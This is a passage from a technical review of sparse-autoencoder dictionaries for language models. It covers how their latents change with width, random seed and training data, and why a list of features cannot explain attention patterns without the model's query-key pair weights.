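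Leask and colleagues applied this method to eight dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much compute, so they used cosine similarity instead. In GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and they classed these as novel. Going from 768 latents to 1,536, they found 657 novel ones, or 43% of the larger dictionary.

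One of the 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.589 higher on inputs where this latent is active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's is 0.293 higher. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern, which is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was missing information rather than just dividing it up more coarsely.

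A dictionary of 768 latents is tiny, only as wide as GPT-2's residual stream, so the 43% shouldn't be applied to a modern suite. It matters more whether the shortfall disappears as dictionaries get wider. In GPT-2, the squared error falls from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.46 at 12,288 and 1.14 at 98,304, and the last doubling still removes 6% of the remaining error. In Gemma Scope, going from 16K to 32K latents lowers the error from 1.72 to 1.59. Each doubling in GPT-2 removes less than the one before, so the error may have a floor. But a flat error curve wouldn't mean that the list of latents had become stable, since a dictionary can keep splitting and merging latents without missing anything.

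#### Latents made of other latents

To see how much merging goes on, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries to describe 49,152 directions, and used about four per direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of the entries active for a latent, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

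The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, so a large dictionary's latents are, at least in part, combinations of latents that are separate in a smaller dictionary. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's directions. "German", "scientist" and "famous" would describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, and distinguishing the two is of some use in GPT-2's predictions. The information that distinguishes them may be in the remaining 45%, in which case the Einstein latent combines those three features with something specific to Einstein.

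Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, but their results make it hard to treat the widest dictionary in a suite as just the most complete version of the same list.

#### Rare concepts

The novel latents also raise the question of how wide a dictionary would have to be to cover rare concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. This is unsurprising, because a latent reduces the average training loss in proportion to how often it is useful. Suppose a concept comes up once in a million tokens, and giving it a latent would reduce the loss by one unit each time. If splitting a common latent, active once in a thousand tokens,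 would reduce the loss by only a hundredth of a unit each time, the split would still reduce the average loss ten times as much. Training would therefore favor using a spare latent for the split.

Dividing L0 by the width gives the average frequency of a latent, which is a rough guide to scale. With about 50 active latents per token, a latent in Llama Scope's 128K dictionaries activates on average once per 2,600 tokens. Lowering that average to once per million tokens would take 50 million latents at the same L0. Real dictionaries contain many latents far rarer than their average, so smaller ones could still find some one-in-a-million concepts, but the layer-complete widths are far too small to have room for many.

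Rare latents are also hard to distinguish from failed ones. He et al. count a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire once in 100,000 tokens, and accept dictionaries in which about 10% of latents are inactive. They note that the inactive latents include both ultra-rare features and training failures.

### Dictionaries that differ only by random seed

A random seed sets a dictionary's weights at the start of training. If dictionaries recovered a fixed list of features, changing the seed shouldn't matter much.

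Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32K latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both dictionaries were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For 131K-latent dictionaries on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

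Adding more seeds helped, but with nine dictionaries for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of each one's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. That is roughly 100,000 unmatched latents in total, three times as many as a single dictionary contains. Many of them were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other dictionary responded to something else.

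Overlap also fell as dictionaries got wider, but the premise requires it to rise. Longer training increased overlap, and the older ReLU dictionaries were more stable across seeds than TopK ones.

In the most detailed follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16K latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. This overlap is much higher than in Pythia or Llama, but the model, site and width were different, and the matching rule was looser because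 it compared only decoder directions.

JumpReLU dictionaries, the kind in both Gemma Scope suites, did somewhat better, with 3% to 5% of latents unstable in the same setting. The unstable share of the TopK dictionaries levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training didn't remove the problem.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable latents matter by removing latents from the reconstruction and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones fire less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Most unstable latents responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor" or "wr", whereas stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammar or meaning.

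The unstable directions lay mostly in a region of activation space that was much the same from run to run, though each run divided it up differently. A small synthetic test showed how this can happen. It used 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, even though the plane itself was easy to find.

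This weakens the claim that dictionaries invent their latents, but it doesn't help much with building an inventory, because a reviewer needs individual entries and "something in this region" is hard to search for. Unstable latents have a low average impact, but so would a feature that matters only in rare situations, however important it was when active. If such a feature gets a latent in 5% of runs, a reviewer would need about 14 dictionaries for an even chance that at least one contains it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that rare or context-specific latents vary substantially across seeds, and that often fewer than half of all latents stay the same.

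A convincing label does not show that a latent will recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable across seeds, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score highly.

Users can't run this check on the first Gemma Scope because every dictionary in it started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, but only in the four-layer sets and for one combination of width and sparsity.

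### What the training text leaves out

A dictionary can only learn from activations that its training text produces. Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like that used for Gemma 1, which is mostly English, and then measured delta loss on several parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. The dictionaries did best on DeepMind's mathematics problems, perhaps because these are formulaic, and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suspect the Europarl result is due to the shortage of other languages in the training text.

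That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on more multilingual text. Delta loss also depends on the task, so similar errors may raise the loss more on Europarl. Either way, if a reviewer searches these dictionaries for a concept that the model handles mainly in Finnish, for example, an empty result is even weaker evidence of its absence than usual.

Chat is the more important case, since people mostly use models tuned to follow instructions. Most of the Gemma 2 dictionaries, and all those in Llama Scope, come from base models. Reusing them on the chat versions works fairly well by the usual measures. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 replies with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and spliced in two sets of dictionaries, one from the base model and one trained on the tuned model's activations. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the tuned model's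 dictionaries did.

FVU, which compares activations directly, showed a larger gap. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because tuning mostly changes the weight of features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. Base dictionaries would then reconstruct the chat model's activations less well without doing much harm to its predictions. If this is right, the features that base dictionaries miss are the ones chat training added, which a safety reviewer would want listed.

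The comparison may also understate the gap. The tuned model's dictionaries were trained on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting, not on conversations, so they too had few chances to learn chat-specific latents. The harmful-intent experiment by Smith and colleagues showed that real chat data helps.

Llama Scope tested all 64 residual-stream dictionaries on 4,000 real chat histories run through the instruction-tuned Llama and found no significant deterioration except at the last layer. There were no chat-trained dictionaries for comparison, so the test shows that the base latents still describe the chat model's activations reasonably well, but not what else a dictionary trained on chat would have contained.

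Google DeepMind trained its dictionaries for the tuned Gemma 3 models on real chat replies. But it started each one from the matching base-model dictionary, reasoning that most latents carry over, so the resulting set of latents is still largely a revision of one learned from pretraining text.

### Whether neighbouring layers fill the gaps

Skipping layers may leave out less than the number of missing layers suggests, because blocks only add to the residual stream. A direction present after layer 10 will usually still be there after layer 11 unless something cancels it. If neighbouring layers share most of their features, three well-placed dictionaries in a 46-layer model could list most of what the residual stream contains.

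When Google DeepMind first tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, many of the latents were redundant, with different layers contributing nearly the same concept. The team had to change the procedure so that choosing a latent at an early layer excluded the most similar latents at later layers. They mention this redundancy only in passing and don't say how many latents were redundant.

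Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose point out that these dictionaries all started from the same seed, so two at neighbouring layers began with identical directions and then trained on similar activations. Some of the matches may come from that shared starting point. Using different seeds would create the reverse problem. If two dictionaries for the *same* layer share only 30% or 42% of their latents, a low match between neighbouring layers is weak evidence that the model's features have changed. A fair test would train dictionaries from several seeds at each layer and compare the match between layers with the match within one.

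Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to this. Across the layers of GPT-2, most latents with a match in the next layer also recurred across seeds. So there is probably a core of features that persist from layer to layer and that almost any dictionary will find. There is little evidence that the rarer latents, which a sampled suite is most likely to miss, also persist.

Even if neighbouring layers share most of their features, layers further apart may share fewer. In Gemma 2 27B, layer 16 is six layers from the nearest dictionary and the last layer is eleven away. If 95% of features survived each step and the losses were spread evenly, about 74% would survive six steps and 57% would survive eleven. Real losses are probably uneven, with some features lasting through most of the model and others for only a layer or two. The long-lived features would then survive at higher rates than these, while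 the short-lived ones could appear and disappear between the sampled layers.

The overlap argument also applies only to the residual stream. A dictionary for layer 22 won't isolate what the attention heads wrote at layer 16. Some of that contribution will still be in the stream, but as a small part of a large vector, so it can easily end up in the error term. Both Gemma Scope papers list matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem. For now, it seems reasonable to rely on overlap between layers for common features in the residual stream, but not for much else.

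## Why a list of features does not say where attention goes

Suppose someone trained enough dictionaries to fix the sampling problem, so that every feature in the residual stream had a latent at every layer. A reviewer could then list what the model represents at each position of a text. But to explain the model's computation, the reviewer would also need to know how information moves between positions, which happens only through attention. The argument for a complete account therefore assumes that the features at two positions determine how attention acts between them.

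### Writing an attention score in latents

An attention head computes its scores from residual-stream vectors, and a residual-stream dictionary describes those same vectors. This makes it possible to rewrite a score in terms of latents. Take a query position $q$ and a position $k$ that it might attend to. The dictionary splits each residual vector into a sum over latents, a bias and an error term:

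$$x_q = u_q + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = u_k + b + \varepsilon_k, \qquad u_q = \sum_m f_m(x_q)\, d_m, \qquad u_k = \sum_n f_n(x_k)\, d_n.$$

The bias $b$ is the same at every position, while the other two parts vary. Merging the head's query and key matrices into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ turns the attention score into

$$s_{qk} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed, so one can multiply it out like a product of two brackets. Three parts at each end give nine products:

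$$\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{qk} ={}& u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k && \text{(latents with latents)}\\
&+ u_q^\top W_{QK}\, b + b^\top W_{QK}\, u_k + b^\top W_{QK}\, b && \text{(bias terms)}\\
&+ \varepsilon_q^\top W_{QK}\,(u_k + b) + (u_q + b)^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_q^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_k && \text{(error terms)}
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is itself a sum over pairs of latents, one at each position:

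$$\frac{u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_q)\, f_n(x_k)\, P_{mn}, \qquad P_{mn} = \frac{d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The pair weight $P_{mn}$ is the amount that latent $m$ at the query position and latent $n$ at the key position add to the attention score when each has an activation of 1. It depends on the head's weights and the two latents' directions, but not on the text. Every head has its own table of pair weights, and a list of latents doesn't include it.

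The idea dates from early 2024, when He, Ge and colleagues decomposed attention scores into pairs of latents in a six-layer transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello (*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*). At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues applied the full expansion to a production language model (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). They kept the bias and error terms, so their terms add up to the actual score. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025) and Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026) leave the error out. Liu and Deng's reason is that a well-trained dictionary captures the dominant structure of the residual stream, but such a dictionary may still not capture what a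 given head uses.

With RMSNorm, the expansion still holds if one takes the divisors from the actual run and divides every term by the same two numbers. But each divisor depends on the whole vector at its position, so a pair's weight and its two activations aren't enough to calculate that pair's contribution. Liu and Deng instead normalise each latent's direction separately, which they acknowledge is an approximation. In models with rotary position encoding, including Gemma and Llama, a pair's weight also depends on the distance between the two positions.

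### Competition between positions

Even an exact score doesn't determine how much attention a position gets, because softmax makes the positions compete. For any two of them, A and B,

$$\frac{a_{qA}}{a_{qB}} = e^{\,s_{qA} - s_{qB}}.$$

Of the nine products, those that involve the key-side bias drop out of this difference. They have the same value at every key position, apart from the effects of normalisation and distance, so softmax cancels them. The product of the query-side bias and a key latent does vary between positions. In a multiple-choice prompt, Kamath and colleagues found heads in which the query-side bias interacted with latents for correct answers, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers whatever was active at the query position.

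The simplest case has two positions, A and B, and one relevant latent each for the query and the key. Suppose the query latent has an activation of 2, and the key latent has an activation of 1 at A and 0 at B. If the head's pair weight is +1.5, the scores are $2 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 3$ for A and 0 for B, so A gets $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95%, of the attention. If the pair weight is −1.5 instead, the scores are −3 and 0, and A gets 5%. The latents and their activations are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who had only the list couldn't tell which position gets most of the attention.

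When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, they found two groups of attention heads that compare the colour with the fruit. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" latents raised the attention score in one group and lowered it in the other. For "red", the signs were reversed. Shifting the query-side input to these heads from "yellow" towards "red" changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

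Pair weights still don't determine how much attention passes between two positions, because that also depends on the scores of the other positions. In the example with a weight of +1.5, if the text contains 20 positions like B, each with a score of 0, A's share falls from 95% to 50%. With 200 such positions, it falls to 9%. If there is instead only one B, plus a position C that scores 5 because of an unrelated latent, A gets 12%. In each case, the latents at the query position and at A are unchanged, and so is the score between them.

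Friedman and colleagues looked for cases like C in GPT-2 Small, where they trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head. They used skip-gram rules to describe when an output latent fires. Each rule requires one latent at an earlier position and another at the current one. For example, one output latent fires when "com" comes after "://", which suggests it marks the end of a web address. But if "twitter" is also in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the latent fires less.

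Friedman and colleagues call a latent like the one for "twitter" a distractor. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and output activations were lower on average in those examples. To check that the distractor was the cause, they placed a word that triggers it at the start of matching texts, using only heads in the first layer. Activation fell further as they added more copies of the word. It's unclear how many output latents have a distractor, since the paper gives over a quarter, over a third and a majority, apparently for different sets of latents. Someone who labels a latent from its strongest examples is unlikely to notice a distractor, because distractors tend to be missing from those examples.

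Kamath and colleagues concede that their expansion explains attention scores but not attention patterns, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others. Their method gives the negative contributions at every position, but they had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

Displaying the attention pattern doesn't solve this problem, and researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain even in a single text. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that the weights correlated poorly with each input's importance to the output, but a later paper found them informative under certain conditions.

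### The size of the table

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has $16{,}384^2$, or about 268 million, pair weights per head, and a dictionary of 65K latents has about 4.3 billion. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so even Llama Scope's narrower dictionaries give about a trillion pair weights for the whole model.

It is hard to find a description of the table of pair weights that a person can read and that holds across texts. Computing the weights is easier. Each latent has one query vector and one key vector per head, and a pair weight is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Few pairs are active at once. If 50 latents are active at each of two positions, only 2,500 pairs contribute to the score between those positions.

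Some results suggest that this is possible. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, an informal write-up, used Gemma Scope to compute such tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B without running the model. The connections it found were often somewhat meaningful, though the QK connections were generally harder to interpret than the OV ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plotted pair weights between crosscoder latents and found them quite sparse, so a reader could perhaps ignore most of the table.

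To reduce the table, Friedman and colleagues took 100 key latents for each output latent and the 100 best-matching query latents for each key latent, then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. They found that about 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of output latents well, though results were worse in later layers. However, they tested whether the rules could separate an output latent's strongest activations from texts where it was inactive. Ordinary text also contains many weak activations, which are probably harder to predict.

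A large pair weight also does not by itself explain where a head attends, because many smaller weights may add up to more. Kamath and colleagues describe a prompt in which Haiku has to complete the name "Aunt Mary Sue". Latents for "Mary" at the query position interacted with latents for the token after "Mary". Separately, latents for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. The researchers call even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

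### What attention-output dictionaries record

Most of the layer-complete suites include attention-output dictionaries, but these describe only what the heads have already combined, so they don't show where the heads attend.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) is the main early work on attention SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on the joined head outputs $z_i$, the same site as in Gemma Scope, for every layer of GPT-2 Small and single layers of two other models. In GPT-2 Small, between 3 and 21 latents were active on an average token. Replacing a layer's attention output with zeros raises the model's loss, and using the SAE's reconstruction instead avoided 76% to 99% of that rise. The researchers judged 80% of the GPT-2 latents they sampled to be interpretable. Results were weaker for layer 6 of the larger Gemma 2B,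 where 90 latents were active on an average token, the reconstruction avoided 75% of the rise in loss, and the researchers judged 66% of sampled latents interpretable.

Many of the latents concern context that attention has brought in. Some track whether the current sentence is a question, for example, or the general subject of the text, such as pets. Others involve induction, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier. One of these fires when the current token came just before "board" earlier in the text, which makes "board" likely to come next.

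Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten latents most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related to one another in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two unrelated tasks. For example, one head in layer 10 both copies digits and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. A description of where such a head attends would need separate conditions for each task.

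In two cases, the output latents led to a discovery about where heads attend. Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads that had seemed redundant. The latents associated with one of them mostly fired when at least two preceding tokens matched an earlier sequence. Kissane and colleagues tested this by measuring attention directly. On random repeated tokens, this head's average attention to the expected position rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two or more tokens matched, while the other head's was about 0.7 from the start. In real text, breaking the longer match reduced the first head's attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's stayed at 0.43.

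In the other case, the model must complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom left, Anna gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that certain heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, which makes later heads attend less to that name, but they didn't know what the signal encoded. Kissane and colleagues found latents for whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". Changing the names and shifting their positions while keeping their relation to "and" preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, but changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

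These results show that output latents can supply useful hypotheses about attention. However, to connect the latents to attention patterns, the researchers also needed direct measurements for the induction heads and an existing account of the circuit for the name task. Both results come from a model of about 100 million parameters.

The limitation follows from what an attention output is. Before its threshold, the activation of an output latent at position $i$ is

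$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\; w_h \cdot v^{h}_j + \text{constant},$$

where $w_h$ is the part of the latent's encoder direction for head $h$. One can split this sum by source position to find out which earlier tokens contributed, as Kissane and colleagues did. But the attention weights $a^{h}_{ij}$ have to come from the recorded run, because the output alone doesn't determine them. If a word occurs twice with the same value vector in some head, a 90/10 split of attention between the two occurrences gives the same output as a 10/90 split. A dictionary that reconstructed the output perfectly would have identical latents in both cases. It records what arrived, and the reason the head fetched it is in the queries and keys. Kissane and colleagues list the QK computation among the things they leave unexplained.

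In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team reached the same conclusion in an informal update, *Progress on Attention*. They say that attention-output latents don't help explain how attention patterns form. They add that these latents have no fixed assignment to heads, since each head's contribution varies with the prompt, and that one can display their activations only at the position that receives the information. Adding the latents to the team's circuit diagrams was moderately useful, but less so than expected, because the new latents were often easy to guess from the ones already there. The team considered the core remaining problem to be why models attend where they do. In their example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to select which answer to attend to, and all the interesting logic is in that selection.

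#### Low-dimensional attention outputs

Attention outputs also cause trouble for dictionaries as objects in their own right. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions the activations at each site really use. Their measure is the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

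where the singular values $\sigma_k$ give the spread of the activations along successive directions. If the spread were equal in all directions, the effective rank would equal the full dimension. For attention outputs it was about 60% of the full dimension, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping just 39% of the dimensions of the attention output recovered over 99% of the loss, whereas the other two sites needed more than 95%.

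Effective rank seems to affect how many latents a dictionary uses. Across the Llama Scope dictionaries, sites with a lower effective rank had more dead latents, meaning latents that never fired in 10 million tokens. A randomly initialised latent may never become active because it points mostly in directions along which attention outputs hardly vary, though Wang and colleagues say the cause is unresolved. When they trained dictionaries with a million latents on Llama's attention outputs in the ordinary way, 87% of the latents were dead. When they instead initialised the latents in the directions along which the outputs do vary, and used a different optimiser, fewer than 1% were dead.

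Wang and colleagues confirm that Llama Scope's attention dictionaries take the output after $W_O$. They also found that $W_O$ causes much of the compression, so Gemma Scope's dictionaries, which take the head outputs before $W_O$, may be less affected. An attention dictionary can have fewer usable latents than its width suggests. Better initialisation can fix this, but it adds no information about attention scores.

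### What a perfect residual dictionary would settle

Most of these objections would not hold if a residual-stream dictionary reproduced the residual vectors perfectly. Attention scores are a fixed function of those vectors, so one could compute every score from the dictionary's latents and bias and the head's published weights, then apply softmax to get the attention pattern. This would include the scores for distractors, because the dictionary would describe their positions too.

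The reply is right that attention depends on no hidden variable that would need its own dictionary. Models with rotary encoding also use position, but anyone can count positions. There is also some evidence that latents and weights are informative together even with today's dictionaries. Liu and Deng used pair weights to predict which residual latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B would strongly direct the next layer's attention. They then tested each of these latents on a text where it fires strongly, comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing another latent of similar size active at the same position. For latents flagged for their role in queries, removal changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison latent, based on the median in each set of tests. For keys, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

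The features at all the available positions determine a head's attention pattern once the positions themselves and the head's weights are also given. But the weights then supply everything that the list of features leaves out, and two models with exactly the same list of latents could attend to different positions. The raw residual vectors and the weights also determine every attention pattern, without a dictionary. People train dictionaries to get a description they can understand, and for attention that description would have to cover the pair weights and the competition between positions.

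The reply also assumes a perfect dictionary. In a real one, the error term enters the score at both ends. To get a sense of how much this could matter, suppose that the reconstruction (latents plus bias) carries 70% of the squared length of the residual vector at each position, and that the error is orthogonal to it. This is in the range of the explained variance in Llama Scope's charts. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which $W_{QK}$ can stretch a vector, and give both residual vectors a length of one. Then, leaving out the common factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the parts of the score satisfy

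$$\begin{aligned}
|\text{reconstruction with reconstruction}| &\le 0.70\,\sigma,\\
|\text{mixed terms}| &\le 2\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}\;\sigma \approx 0.92\,\sigma,\\
|\text{error with error}| &\le 0.30\,\sigma.
\end{aligned}$$

These are upper bounds rather than measured values, and the three parts can't all reach them at once. The real error terms may be much smaller, for example if the error lies mostly in directions that don't affect the head's scores. Still, the mixed terms have the highest bound, even though the error makes up only 30% of the squared length at each end. Their bound stays above the reconstruction's until the reconstruction carries 80% of the squared length, and at 99% it is still about a fifth of the reconstruction's. Softmax can then amplify a modest error. In the two-position example, an error that reduced A's score from 3 to 1 would lower A's share from 95% to 73%.

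How well a dictionary reconstructs a vector is a poor guide to how well it reproduces attention. The discussion accompanying *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* reports that ordinary reconstruction needed about 16,000 latents, as many as a residual-stream SAE for the same layer, to reproduce attention patterns about as well as the paper's own method. It suggests that much of the variation within a head's query and key space comes from the residual stream and is irrelevant to attention. A dictionary can use latents on that variation and miss a small component that changes the attention pattern.

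Error terms kept Kamath and colleagues from fully tracing how Haiku picks the year World War II ended from three options. They found the heads that attend to the right option and the "correct answer" latents that make them attend to it. They then tried to find out how the model had computed those latents. They saw that latents for 1945 and for the end of the war contributed, but error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

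## Methods that explain attention patterns

The model's weights and a residual-stream dictionary at every layer are enough to compute any attention score, apart from the error terms' contribution, but explaining the scores takes further work. Some researchers use existing dictionaries and study how their latents interact inside a head. Others look for structure in a head's own queries and keys, often without any dictionary. A few have tried to train a replacement for the attention layer that is easier to interpret.

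### Methods that reuse dictionaries

#### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues designed QK attributions to add an explanation of attention patterns to attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes what a model does on one prompt. Its nodes are active latents, and its edges show how much each latent contributes to later ones. Anthropic's earlier graphs held the attention patterns fixed, so an edge between two positions showed that information had moved but not why the head had attended there. The team said this made the graphs useless for many prompts.

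One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The old graph has a strong edge from latents for "Sally" to the output "Sally". The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it copied that token rather than another.

The new method first works out which heads carried an edge. Take a latent $m$ active at position $j$ and a latent $n$ active at position $i$ one layer later. The head loading of head $h$ is its share of the edge between them:

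$$\text{loading}_h = f_m(x_j)\, f_n(x_i)\,\big(d_n^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_m\big)\, a^h_{ij}.$$

The bracket measures how strongly the head turns the earlier latent's direction into the later one's, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight. For the heads with the largest loadings, the researchers then expand the attention score into products of latents, biases and error terms, and rank these products by size.

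Head loadings are practical only between latents in adjacent layers. Across more layers, information can pass through many chains of heads. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a signal can go through any one head or skip attention at each layer, which gives $33^{10}$ routes (about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$) across ten layers. Kamath and colleagues broke up these chains with residual-stream SAEs at every layer, because the alternatives they considered accumulated larger reconstruction errors. With this choice, effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

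This choice matters for the published suites because they all contain residual-stream SAEs at every layer. Kamath and colleagues used Anthropic's own dictionaries for Haiku, but the procedure does not require them.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because query latents for first names interact with key latents for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads then copy to the "Sally" position the information that this name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their queries match names, and more specifically the names of aunts or uncles.

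To test this, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, about 3% to 10% of all heads. At the "Sally" token, they scaled the latents for names of aunts and uncles, but only inside the QK computation of those heads. When they removed the latents, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the latents direct attention on this prompt, since the intervention did not change the information available for copying.

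Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. A correct explanation of one head's pattern may therefore explain little about the output.

The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt involves two kinds of match, one based on "Mary" and one on names of aunts and uncles, and the cross terms between them contribute little. A single pair of directions couldn't produce this pattern, because the product of the two matching terms would equal the product of the two cross terms, so the matching terms couldn't both be large while the cross terms were small. The head must make at least two separate comparisons and add the results.

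To study antonyms, the researchers prompted Haiku for the opposite of "petit" (small) in French. In earlier work, they had guessed that special heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they couldn't explain what triggers those heads. The new method traced the change from "small" to "large" to a limited set of heads. Suppressing "opposite" latents on the query side made the model predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" latents on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

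Kamath and colleagues used the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II to test whether latents can redirect the model's choice. The correct option was B. They reduced the "correct answer" latents on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also added them to option A or option C. They report that these experiments confirmed that the heads attend to whichever option carries the "correct answer" latents, and that the model answers accordingly.

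The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this. The heads that compare the banana with the stated colour also check sums. Given 18 + 5 = 23, query latents for numbers separated by 5 interact with key latents for "5", which raises the attention score in the heads that respond to agreement and lowers it in those that respond to conflict. Replacing the 5 with 6 reverses both effects. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which are computed without latents, are consistent with this, being mostly positive in the agreement heads and mostly negative in the conflict heads.

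These are persuasive accounts of a handful of prompts. They lack an automatic way to explain why other positions received less attention. The other main omission is the effect of position. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the title directly before it, but an interaction between "first name" and "title" latents would favour all the titles equally. Kamath and colleagues leave this for future work.

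#### Reading the weights without any text

Liu and Deng compute pair weights without a prompt. For every head in the next layer, they compute the weights between latents of the same residual dictionary, taken from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. They apply softmax to each row of the resulting table, as if the query latent could attend to every latent in the dictionary at once.

They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten key latents it attends to most receive over 95% of this simulated attention. Averaged over layers, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A key hub is a latent that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention from the ten query latents that attend to it most. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6%, 3% and 1% respectively.

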